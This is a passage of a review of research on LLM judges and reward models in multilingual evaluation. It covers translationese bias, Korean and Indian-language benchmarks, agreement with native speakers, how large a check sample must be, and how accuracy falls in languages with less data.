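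This problem would not arise if both answers in a pair were translations, or if neither were. In M-RewardBench, Google Translate produced both answers, so a general preference for machine-translated text gives neither an advantage. In this respect, the fully translated benchmark is the better controlled of the two.

### Whether judges prefer machine-translated text

Translationese is the traces that translation leaves in a text, such as word order carried over from the source language and stock phrases that a native writer wouldn't choose. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges prefer translationese.

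They started with Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset available in 122 languages, and took 200 items in each of 30 languages, with ten languages at each of three resource levels. The judge saw a reference text and a back-translation of it, produced by machine-translating the text into another language and back again. The translator was NLLB 3.3B, the weaker of the two systems that Gureja and colleagues tried on M-RewardBench. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%, so the judge couldn't simply pick the longer one.

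Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which it made the same choice both times, and calculated

bias severity = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

GPT-4o sometimes chose the machine-translated version at every resource level, and it chose that version much more often in languages with less data. Zhang and colleagues call this a severe bias in favour of machine-translated text.

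The measure doesn't quite support that description. Severity is 0 for a judge that always recognises the reference as better, and about 0.5 for one that sees no difference and picks at random, because half of its consistent choices will go to the machine version by chance. A rise from 0 towards 0.5 in low-resource languages could therefore mean that the judge can't tell good text from bad there, even if it has no preference for translationese. Only a value above 0.5 shows a preference for the machine version. The average for a judge with ordinary fine-tuning was 0.247, so about three-quarters of its consistent choices went to the reference, though it may have preferred the machine version in some languages.

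Some of the references are themselves translations. Zhang and colleagues describe them in their appendix as human-authored or high-quality translated texts, and Belebele consists largely of human translations from English. For the translated items, the experiment compares good translation with bad, which is useful but differs from comparing translation with native writing.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for features that predict when a judge will choose the machine version. One is similarity to English, which they measure by comparing the model's internal representation of a text with its average representation of English texts. The other is how predictable the text is once the model has seen an English translation. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), they calculate the surprisal:

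surprisal = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | English translation, earlier tokens)

Lower values mean more predictable text. Judges chose the machine version more often when it was closer to English or more predictable than the reference. This is a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they can't trace the bias to particular training data. The correlation fits the way many multilingual models are trained, first on mostly English text and then on translated or synthetic examples.

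Experiments in Swedish support the same conclusion. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives language models a human and a machine translation of the same sentence and records which one each model finds more probable. Most models favoured the machine version in most cases, even when the translationese was obvious. Against one set of machine translations, the largest model, Gemma 12B, favoured the human version most often, in 58.33% of cases. These models were not acting as judges, and a judge doesn't have to prefer the more probable text. But the results suggest that a judge influenced by probability would often favour machine translation, even in a language with as much written material as Swedish.

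### A judge trained to ignore translationese

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, DIBJudge, is a training method that separates the features a judge needs from those that go with translationese. It splits the model's internal representation of the input into two parts. The judge bases its decision on the first part, and training limits how much information that part can carry. The second part is trained to predict the two features above, similarity to English and predictability. A further penalty discourages the two parts from varying together, which tends to keep what the second part has learned out of the first. The second part is discarded after training.

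Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge reduced bias severity by 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya (open-ended instructions) and 75% on XL-Sum (news summaries). The absolute severity values for the full method vary between Zhang and colleagues' tables (0.031, 0.083 and 0.147), possibly because the test sets or model sizes differ. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse in every comparison they report, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

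The judge also became more accurate. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 87.53% on MM-Eval, compared with 82.20% for Qwen3-8B itself and 85.29% for mR3, a judge with the same base model and training data. On M-RewardBench it scored 91.37%, compared with 88.58% for mR3. The gain on M-RewardBench is unlikely to come from a reduced bias toward translationese, since both answers in that benchmark are machine translations. DIBJudge also showed less bias toward long answers and its own output, although its training didn't target either bias. The training may work partly by making the judge less dependent on surface features in general.

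### A benchmark written in Korean

The most thorough way to avoid translation is to write the prompts in the language being tested and have its speakers grade the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) did this for Korean with a benchmark called KUDGE. The team wrote 90 prompts covering nine areas of Korean knowledge, each with a model answer and its own grading criteria, and collected answers from 31 language models. Fifteen annotators graded the answers from 1 to 5, with two grading each answer. The two grades were within a point of each other for 84% of answers, and the team dropped the rest. This left 2,506 graded answers, from which the team also made 818 preference pairs.

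Reward models trained only on English preferences did surprisingly well. FsfairX got 90.22% of the Korean pairs right, slightly more than the best LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 89.11%. The pairs are fairly easy, because the chosen answer always has a grade above 3 and the rejected one a grade of 2 or less. Grading single answers was harder. GPT-4o did best, matching the human grade to within half a point 61% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing.

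Four reward models ranked in the opposite order on the English RewardBench and the Korean KUDGE. Skywork-Reward-27B came first on RewardBench with 93.8% and last on KUDGE with 81.05%, while FsfairX came last on RewardBench and first on KUDGE. The KUDGE team suspects that some reward models have been tuned too closely to the English test, but cautions that four models are too few to establish a pattern. Among LLM judges, however, RewardBench scores predicted KUDGE scores better than tests of Korean ability did. English results can therefore help in choosing a judge, which weakens the case for building a benchmark in every language.

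KUDGE also tested whether evaluators can detect false statements. An annotator inserted errors into highly rated answers, and the team kept 54 cases in which all three reviewers recognised the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly chose the original over the altered version 68.52% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 66.67% of the time. The reward models OffsetBias and FsfairX scored 42.59% and 38.89%. With 54 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, so the reward models' results are compatible with guessing.

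The two LLM judges did much worse when they had only the altered answer to grade. Each mentioned the error in 9 of the 54 cases, and GPT-4o found 1 of the 34 errors that involved a single word. An evaluator can therefore agree with Korean annotators on nine pairs in ten and still be of little use for checking facts about Korea. The experiment had no matching set of English errors, so it doesn't show whether the judges would have caught more of them in English.

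### Whether MM-Eval predicts practical results better

A benchmark for evaluators is useful if the evaluators that score well on it also work well in practice. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how M-RewardBench scores relate to downstream performance. Son and colleagues claim to have evidence of such a link for MM-Eval from a best-of-N test, in which a reward model picks one of 32 solutions to multilingual competition mathematics problems.

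The test used solutions from Qwen2.5-3B and five reward models of between 7 and 13 billion parameters, excluding larger reward models so that size wouldn't dominate the comparison. MM-Eval scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in how often the five models picked a correct solution (R² = 0.848, p = 0.0265). The correlations for RewardBench and M-RewardBench were negligible.

Five models are very few for such a claim. An R² of 0.848 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. With only five models, a correlation must reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. A benchmark with a real but moderate correlation would usually fail this test, so the results for M-RewardBench don't show that it has no predictive value. Even if its correlation in this experiment was zero, the two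 benchmarks' correlations would differ by roughly 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

There is also reason to doubt that the relationship would hold for other models. Judging by their sizes, the five reward models are probably the same five as in the main results, where their ranking depends heavily on the safety section. URM, a classifier model, ranks second of the five overall and FsfairX third, but without the safety section FsfairX would be first and URM last. There is no obvious reason why a reward model that favours refusals should be better at recognising a correct solution to a competition problem. If MM-Eval predicts success in mathematics, its predictive power should come mainly from its reasoning section, where FsfairX also leads the five.

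## The case for checking judges against native speakers

MM-Eval's evidence of practical value comes from competition mathematics, where an answer key shows whether the evaluator chose a correct answer. Most tasks people give LLM judges have no answer key. Whether a Bengali summary sounds natural, or which of two Tamil replies about back pain is more helpful, depends on what readers of those languages think. A third way to test a judge is therefore to have native speakers assess the same answers and measure how often the judge agrees with them.

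The case for this check is that a judge stands in for speakers of the language, so it is reliable only if its verdicts match theirs. A good score on English pairs doesn't establish that, and neither does a good score on translated pairs, whose labels come from English. Native speakers reviewed M-RewardBench, but they were checking those labels, not the judges. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language, but a consistent judge could be wrong in all of them. The argument is weaker for questions of fact, since a wrong sum is wrong even if every annotator misses the error.

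### How well people agree with each other

Native speakers also disagree with one another, so even a very good judge won't match them every time. Studies usually report the agreement among the annotators as a ceiling for the judge. That ceiling depends on what the judge is compared with.

Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two answers 85% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 74.5% of pairs. Most studies compare the judge with the majority vote of the three, which is right 93.9% of the time because two correct annotators outvote one who is wrong. A judge as accurate as one annotator would agree with that vote on 80.7% of pairs, and a perfect judge on 93.9%. A judge that agreed with the vote on 74.5% of pairs would look as good as a human, because two annotators agree with each other at the same rate, but it would be right only 78%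 of the time.

Human disagreement still limits how often a judge can agree with native speakers. If three annotators were each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority would be right 78.4% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with it only that often. Estimating this limit requires more than one annotator. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) had only one native speaker each for Hindi, Telugu and Kannada assess answers written in Latin letters, so it could not measure human agreement.

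### GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, describe their work as the first study of LLMs as multilingual evaluators. They tested GPT-4 as an evaluator of 7,373 texts from an application that wrote documents, continued passages and summarised. The texts were in English and eight other languages, all in Joshi classes 4 and 5, the two classes with the most language resources. Three annotators recruited by an outside company assessed each text, which gave more than 20,000 human judgements.

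Annotators graded each text from 0 to 2 on whether it sounded right to a native speaker (linguistic acceptability), the quality of its content, and how well it completed the task. They also marked whether it contained invented facts or offensive material. The table shows results for six of the languages, averaged over tasks and criteria. The F1 score measures how well two sets of grades match, with more weight on the common grades, and 1 is a perfect match. The GPT-4 columns compare its grades with the combined human grade.

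| Language | F1, humans | F1, GPT-4 | Kappa, humans | Kappa, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| French | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Czech | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

GPT-4 looks nearly as good as a person in most of these languages by F1, but close to useless in Chinese and Japanese by kappa. The measures differ because annotators gave most texts good grades, so a judge that always gave the top grade would match them most of the time and still have a kappa of 0. On offensive content, GPT-4 had an F1 of 1.00 and a kappa of 0.00 because the texts contained almost nothing offensive.

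Hada and colleagues warn that kappa can mislead when grades are this lopsided. But the annotators graded the same texts and reached a kappa of 0.35 in Chinese and 0.44 in Japanese. People evidently agreed about some of the weaker texts, and GPT-4 mostly failed to identify them, partly because it gave so many top grades.

A further experiment supports this reading. Hada and colleagues shuffled 10% of the words in some of the texts and had GPT-4 grade their acceptability again. For documents written from a short prompt, GPT-4 didn't lower its grade for any of the Chinese or Japanese texts. They suggest that the languages' flexible word order may explain this, but random shuffling should still produce sentences a native speaker would reject. They recommend comparing a judge's grades with human grades in each language before using it there.

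### Summaries that were meant to be bad

The same team (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) then built a dataset with more bad texts for *METAL*. They had GPT-4 summarise 1,000 news articles, 100 in each of ten languages, and told it to write about half of the summaries badly. The deliberately bad summaries scored almost as well for acceptability as the good ones, with 62% getting the top grade compared with 65%. The two groups differed more in how well they summarised the article.

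Three trained professional annotators, all native speakers, graded each summary on the same five criteria. Reviewers checked samples of their work and sent ambiguous cases back for a second look. Kappa among the annotators was above 0.6 in nearly every case where the grades varied enough for kappa to be meaningful. Some of that agreement must come from the second look, so annotators working without one would probably agree less and set a lower ceiling for judges.

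The table compares the human annotators' F1 scores with those of GPT-4 when given detailed instructions. GPT-4 was the judge that came closest to the annotators overall.

| Language | Acceptability, humans | Acceptability, GPT-4 | Task quality, humans | Task quality, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
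| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

GPT-4 did very badly at judging whether Bengali sounded natural, although Bengali speakers agreed with each other about as well as Swahili speakers did. Google's PaLM 2 did no better, at 0.21. GPT-4 also did badly in Japanese, a class 5 language, yet came close to the human figure in Swahili, which has less data than Bengali. On task quality, it was further below the human figure in English than in Bengali. Resource levels alone would not have predicted these results.

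Each language also had its own annotators, which makes the rows hard to compare. If the Bengali team applied a stricter standard than the Swahili team, a judge with one standard for both languages would agree less with the Bengali team. A parallel test avoids this by giving every language the same labels.

Hada and colleagues also read the judges' explanations and found that a reasonable grade could come with a poor reason. PaLM 2 marked down one Chinese summary for containing no information beyond what was in the article, but a summary shouldn't contain any. Some of the human grades are strange too. In one Hindi summary, a president praised an incident that he had condemned in the original article. All three annotators gave it full marks for task quality, including one who pointed out the mistake. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both gave it 0, which the comparison counts as an error by the judges.

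### Ninety thousand assessments in Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study, with about 91,000 human assessments of answers from 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language, five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Kannada question was why film actors haven't become prominent politicians in Karnataka as they have in neighbouring states.

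The annotators worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in every state and concentrates on rural and marginalised communities. Three of them assessed each item, working on smartphones. In the pairwise task, they chose one of two answers or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. In direct scoring, they graded one answer for its language and for task quality and marked whether it contained false statements. The judge, a version of GPT-4, had similar instructions for both tasks. The pairwise task covered 21,690 comparisons, and direct scoring covered 2,880 answers.

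The table gives Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the ten languages.

| Prompts | Pairwise, humans | Pairwise, humans and GPT-4 | Direct, humans | Direct, humans and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

In the pairwise task, GPT-4 agreed with the combined human verdict on 69% of comparisons. The kappa of 0.49 implies that chance would produce about 39% agreement, so GPT-4 achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance. In direct scoring, it agreed 61% of the time, compared with about 43% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.31.

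Annotators agreed with each other almost as well in direct scoring as in the pairwise task. GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.05 lower than their agreement with each other in the pairwise task, and 0.18 lower in direct scoring. GPT-4 had the advantage of being compared with the annotators' combined verdict, so it was probably further behind a typical annotator than these gaps suggest.

In direct scoring, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators least in Bengali and Odia. The annotators agreed with each other about equally well in all ten languages, so disagreement among them doesn't explain this. GPT-4's higher scores explain much of it. The Odia annotators, for example, gave GPT-3.5's answers an average of 0 out of 5, while GPT-4 gave them 4.6. In the pairwise task, agreement was lowest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, but not Odia, so a judge that is weak in a language at one task isn't necessarily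 weak in it at the other. In Hindi and Kannada, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other.

GPT-4 also called fewer ties than people did. When the annotators found false statements in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for humans. Watts and colleagues looked at some of these cases and found that a confidently written falsehood misled GPT-4 more easily than it misled people.

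The cultural prompts lowered agreement in both tasks. In the pairwise task, human agreement fell by 0.07 and GPT-4's by 0.11, so most of GPT-4's drop may be because people find these answers harder to compare. In direct scoring, human agreement fell by only 0.02, while GPT-4's fell by 0.13. The evidence that GPT-4 lacks cultural knowledge therefore comes mostly from direct scoring.

A judge can disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank the models much as they do, because some of its errors cancel out over many answers. Watts and colleagues compared the human and GPT-4 rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.76 for rankings based on pairwise choices and 0.65 for those based on direct scores. If there were no ties, GPT-4 would have put about 88% and 82% of model pairs in the same order as people did.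 In Bengali direct scoring, tau was only 0.43, which would be about 71% of pairs. Not all of the errors cancel out, since GPT-4 ranked its own answers an average of 1.4 places higher than people did.

The results for single languages are less certain than the number of assessments suggests. Every comparison in Marathi, for instance, comes from the same 20 prompts and 12 models. A few prompts that GPT-4 misinterpreted could noticeably lower its agreement with native speakers in a language. Only ten prompts in each language test cultural knowledge.

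### Checks with newer judges

PARIKSHA's judge predates mid-2024. Researchers have since compared newer judges with native speakers, and the results depend heavily on what the judge has to decide.

*IndicSafe* (2026) had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 answers in South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.64, a higher kappa than GPT-4 reached in either PARIKSHA task. But recognising a refusal is easier than grading how well an answer reads, and the annotators' guidelines closely followed the instructions given to GPT-4o.

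An LLM judge can agree moderately well with native speakers on one question and very little on another. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of three native speakers per language on summaries that might misgender someone. Kappa was 0.42 for whether the summary assumed a person's gender, 0.14 for whether it got the gender wrong, and 0.03 for overall quality. A researcher who had checked only the first question might have trusted GPT-4o with all three.

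The most encouraging recent result comes from *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation that compares the average grade from three LLM judges with the average from three people. The correlation was 0.80 in languages with the most data, 0.77 in the middle group and 0.78 in low-resource languages. *M-GATE* presents this as a direct answer to the concern that judges become unreliable where data are scarce. The correlations are probably higher than a single judge would achieve on ordinary answers, because averaging three grades reduces noise and the sample deliberately includes answers from every part of the scale, which makes it easier to tell good from bad.

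Some researchers check an LLM judge with a second LLM, since that is much easier than finding native speakers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) checked its main judge, Gemma-4-31B, both ways. Gemma labelled whether answers were refusals, and native speakers of five Indian languages each reviewed 320 of its labels. Agreement was almost perfect except in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 labels, or 21%. In all 68 cases, Gemma had labelled the answer a refusal and the reviewer thought it complied. The second LLM, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with Gemma as well in Telugu as in the other languages.

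One Telugu reviewer could be mistaken, but if the reviewer was right, both LLMs made the same error, and comparing their answers could not reveal it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Why Inter-LLM Consensus Is Not Human Alignment". It compares 42 judges with about 87,600 human labels in eight Indian languages, making it one of the largest studies of this kind.

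The reviewers in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* could also see Gemma's label before deciding whether it was correct. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so the near-perfect agreement in the other four languages may be too high. In PARIKSHA and METAL, people gave their own grades.

### Where researchers skip the check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, found only 33 multilingual or low-resource papers among 650 on LLM judges. Of those 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or a benchmark's labels in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither.

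GPT models served as judges in 26 of the papers and were the only judges in ten. A weakness of GPT models in a language such as Telugu would therefore affect a large part of this research, and comparing the papers with each other might not expose it.

The survey's main criticism is that researchers often skip the check in the languages that need it most. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English, because an English dataset with ratings already existed. Another translated an English benchmark into Arabic and relied on evidence that GPT-4 was a good judge in English. Of the eight papers with no check, three involved judging text in low-resource languages. In one of these, GPT-4o was the only judge of Nepali, and the researchers justified the choice by citing earlier work on its multilingual ability.

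In the survey's detailed table, 18 of the 33 papers used a judge in at least one language without documenting a check there. But the table doesn't support the survey's conclusion that validation still happens mostly in English only. Of the 23 papers that checked their judge, 15 did so in every language they used, three in some of the languages, and two only in English. The other three don't specify which languages their figures cover.

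The practice continues in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages that relies on a single judge, Gemma 3 12B. The paper acknowledges that a comparison with human raters is still needed.

The survey makes four recommendations. First, researchers should check a judge in every language where it will be used. Second, they should have people rate at least a small sample, and should report the statistical uncertainty and describe the raters. Third, they should use an LLM judge only where no existing measure works as well, and keep older measures alongside it. One such measure, chrF, compares the letters in an answer with those in a reference text, so it can catch an answer in the wrong variety of a language. Fourth, they should treat knowledge of a culture, or of a field such as medicine, as separate from knowledge of the language. A judge that reads Hindi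 well may still not know enough to grade medical advice in Hindi.

### How many items a check needs

A small sample is better than none, but it can reveal only large problems. The table shows what we can conclude if a judge agrees with native speakers on 80% of a random sample of pairs. The last column assumes 50% agreement by chance.

| Items checked | Agreement found | 95% interval for agreement | Same interval as kappa |
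|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% | 0.34 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% | 0.52 to 0.67 |

With 50 items, the judge might be as good as a careful annotator or wrong about a third of the time. With 100 items, we could tell that it is better than guessing, but not whether it is better or worse than a judge with 85% agreement in another language. A study would need about 900 items in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point difference.

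Many published checks are much smaller than this. *Script Gap* (2025) used an LLM to judge whether a medical model had understood patients' messages in Indian languages and Nepali, and compared its judgments with those of human annotators on 20 messages per language. Agreement was 95% in Hindi and 75% in Nepali, a difference of four messages. The confidence intervals overlap, running from 76% to 99% for Hindi and from 53% to 89% for Nepali. Agreement was 10 percentage points higher in Hindi than in Kannada, but kappa was lower (0.64 against 0.68) because it also depends on how often each label appears.

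*M-GATE*'s correlation of 0.78 for low-resource languages is also uncertain, because it comes from 100 items and has an interval from 0.67 to 0.86. The true correlation could be well below the 0.80 found in high-resource languages, so the check doesn't establish that the judges are equally good in both.

These intervals assume the items are independent, but the 320 Telugu labels came from only 16 prompts, each used with four models and five variations in wording. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. With different prompts, the Telugu result might have been much better or much worse. For the same number of human assessments, a researcher generally learns more from one answer to each of many prompts than from many answers to a few.

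### Scarce, costly and divided raters

The main objection to checking a judge is that it requires the same scarce speakers the judge was meant to replace, but it needs them for only a sample of the answers. At the five minutes per item that Watts and colleagues report, having three people assess 100 items takes 25 hours. That would cost 3,000 rupees at PARIKSHA's rate of 10 rupees per assessment (several times the Indian minimum wage), or between $350 and $750 at the rates in Hada and colleagues' first study. Assessing 900 items would take 225 hours, compared with roughly 7,600 for all of PARIKSHA.

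Cost is therefore a poor excuse for not checking a judge in Hindi or Bengali, where companies such as Karya can find annotators, but a better one in languages with no such company and few speakers online. The survey found no papers covering indigenous languages of the Americas or Pacific Island languages, and only three languages of sub-Saharan Africa were covered. An unchecked judge may still be inaccurate in these languages, but researchers who can't find speakers can publish its scores as long as they make clear that nobody has tested it in that language.

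Other researchers with access to native speakers have kept them as the main evaluators. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which tests health chatbots in India, had 23 native speakers assess the answers and used LLM judges only for comparison. It cites the judges' poor record in multilingual and multicultural settings.

A more fundamental objection is that native speakers' judgments vary with their dialect, region and education, and with the instructions they get. Most of PARIKSHA's annotators had never seen an LLM's answers before, and they found the idea of a hallucination tricky and had to search the web to check facts. METAL's annotators were trained professionals, and reviewers checked their work. These differences may partly explain why METAL's annotators agreed with each other more, and they mean that an agreement ceiling from one study doesn't apply to another.

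Annotators can also stray from the criterion they were told to grade. When METAL's annotators graded the language of one Arabic summary, two of them took off a point and commented mainly that it was too short and left things out. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave it full marks for language, and the comparison counted both models as wrong. Some disagreement between judges and people is of this kind, so it is worth reading individual cases before attributing a low agreement rate to the judge.

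Differences between groups of speakers are harder to deal with. None of the three large studies collected enough information about its annotators to compare regions or dialects. If a judge agreed with city speakers on 90% of answers and with rural speakers on 60%, a study with equal numbers of both would report 75%, and one that recruited only in the city would report 90%. This is why the survey recommends that researchers document who their raters were. A chatbot for farmers in Odisha needs a judge that agrees with Odia-speaking farmers, and a judge that often agrees with professional translators may not.

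## Whether accuracy falls in languages with less data

Evaluators are generally less accurate in languages with less data, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the evaluator. Among the languages researchers have tested, the strongest judges score a point or two lower in those with less data, while small reward models can score 10 or more points lower. These tests rarely include the languages with the least data, so the drop there is mostly unknown.

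### Scores by language on M-RewardBench

Gureja and colleagues averaged the scores of all their evaluators in each language and reported a high of 68.7% in Portuguese and a low of 62.8% in Arabic. The individual results they list give somewhat different averages: 70.5% in Portuguese, 66.1% in Arabic, and a low of 64.1% in Persian. In both sets of averages, the gap between the best and worst languages is about 6 points.

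The table shows the average results of four of the evaluators in eight of the languages. URM and Tülu 2.5 are classifier models, and the other two are LLM judges.

| Language | Joshi class | All 23 evaluators | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemma 2 9B | URM 8B | Tülu 2.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 4 | 70.5 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| German | 5 | 69.8 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| Romanian | 3 | 68.6 | 83.2 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 71.3 |
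| Japanese | 5 | 67.4 | 83.2 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 63.1 |
| Arabic | 3 | 66.1 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 61.9 |
| Hindi | 4 | 64.7 | 83.2 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 56.3 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 64.4 | 82.4 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| Persian | 4 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 57.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy varies little, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Tülu 2.5 gets three-quarters of the Portuguese pairs right but only 56.3% of the Hindi ones, where guessing would get about 50%. Testing it only in German, French and Spanish would not reveal the low Hindi score.

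The LLM judges' advantage over the other evaluators on M-RewardBench comes from the languages where evaluators are less accurate. In Portuguese, the 14 judges and the nine classifier and implicit models both average 70.5%. In Persian, the judges average 66.7% and the others 60.1%.

Gureja and colleagues conclude that evaluators do better in languages with more data. Average accuracy supports this, at 69.4% for languages in Joshi class 5, 67.7% for class 4 and 66.8% for class 3. Between class 5 and class 3, accuracy falls by 1.2 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 7.6 points for Tülu 2.5. But the classes overlap a good deal. Romanian, in class 3, has a higher average than Japanese, in class 5, and a much higher average than Hindi and Persian, in class 4.

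These results cover only the upper part of the scale. Nearly all of M-RewardBench's languages are in classes 3 to 5, so its languages with less data are ones like Greek and Hebrew, which still have a strong presence on the web. The exception is traditional Chinese, but it shares a column with simplified Chinese in the published results, and a model trained on a lot of text in one already has some ability in the other. M-RewardBench therefore provides no real evidence about Zulu, Bhojpuri or the thousands of languages with even fewer resources.

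Accuracy could fall slowly through the upper classes and then drop sharply, so it would be risky to estimate accuracy in the lower classes by subtracting another point or so for each. An evaluator with limited ability in a language may still pick the better answer, but one with almost no ability in it can only choose at random.

### MM-Eval's four low-resource languages

MM-Eval includes Basque, Galician, Swahili and Telugu, which Son and colleagues class as low-resource. They report that evaluators scored 12.8% lower in low-resource languages than in English on the linguistics section and 18.4% lower on the safety section. On reasoning, the evaluators did better in low-resource languages.

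The linguistics figure depends entirely on Galician, the only low-resource language in that section, which has 75 pairs. Averaged over 11 of the 12 evaluators, accuracy was 84% in English, between 77% and 79% in Spanish, Italian and Catalan, and 71% in Galician. German came last at 63% even though it is a high-resource language, so the German items are probably harder. The Galician items may also be harder than the English ones, by an amount that can't be worked out from the scores.

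The safety section has three low-resource languages, and evaluators did much better in one of them than in the other two. These are the percentages of pairs in which three of the evaluators preferred the refusal:

| Evaluator | English | Japanese | Galician | Basque | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52 | 38 | 53 | 33 | 38 |
| Skywork-Reward | 91 | 82 | 87 | 65 | 66 |
| URM | 78 | 66 | 78 | 43 | 41 |

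All three evaluators did nearly as well in Galician as in English, or slightly better. Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish, so a model can apply much of what it has learned from those languages. Basque has no known relatives, and Swahili's relatives also have little data. The amount of data in a language may therefore matter less when a model has seen plenty of text in a similar language.

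The drop in Basque and Swahili is large compared with the standard error of about 5 points per figure. But a preference for machine-translated text, which only the rejected answers contain, would also produce low scores. GPT-4 scored 38% in both Japanese and Swahili, which is another reason not to attribute every low score to a shortage of data.

The language-mixing section shows no clear effect of resource level. The same 11 evaluators average 70% in Basque, the section's only low-resource language, and also in Vietnamese and Bengali, which Son and colleagues class as high-resource and medium-resource respectively.

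### Why reasoning was easier in Telugu than in English

GPT-4o picked the correct solution in 90% of the Telugu reasoning pairs and 78% of the English ones. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4 were less accurate in English than in any of the other 10 languages. They are unlikely to understand Telugu better than English, so the difference must come from the pairs.

Qwen2.5-72B wrote the solutions separately in each language. Son and colleagues suggest that its mistakes in high-resource languages are convincing, as in its English solution to the problem about Eliza's pay, which gets only the overtime wrong. In low-resource languages its reasoning is more often plainly wrong, so an evaluator needs less skill to reject it.

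An evaluator can rank more pairs correctly in a language it understands less well if the wrong solutions in that language are worse. Suppose that in English it scores the correct solution 1 point above the wrong one on average, and that this difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. It then ranks 84% of the pairs correctly. Suppose also that in Telugu its scores are noisier, which raises the standard deviation to 1.5, but the wrong solutions are worse, which raises the average difference to 2 points. It then ranks 91% of the pairs correctly.

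The number of pairs suggests another reason. The problems come from MGSM, which has the same 250 in each language. Son and colleagues had Qwen solve each problem 32 times and needed one correct and one incorrect solution to make a pair. This left 222 problems in Telugu and 215 in Swahili, but only 115 in English. Qwen presumably solved most of the other 135 English problems correctly every time. If so, the English set contains mainly problems that are difficult for a strong model, while the Telugu set also includes many easy ones.

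This problem can affect any test in which a language model writes the wrong answers separately in each language. Translating the same wrong answers into every language would avoid it, which is one advantage of a parallel test.

### What happened when Bengali and Kazakh were added

Laskar and colleagues built *MM-JudgeBench* to test judges of answers about images. Its main part has about 1,240 preference pairs in each of 25 languages. The images stay the same across languages, and only the text is translated.

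| Judge | English | Bengali | Kazakh | Average, 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.6 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 71.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 66.4 | 62.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 59.8 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 57.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 |

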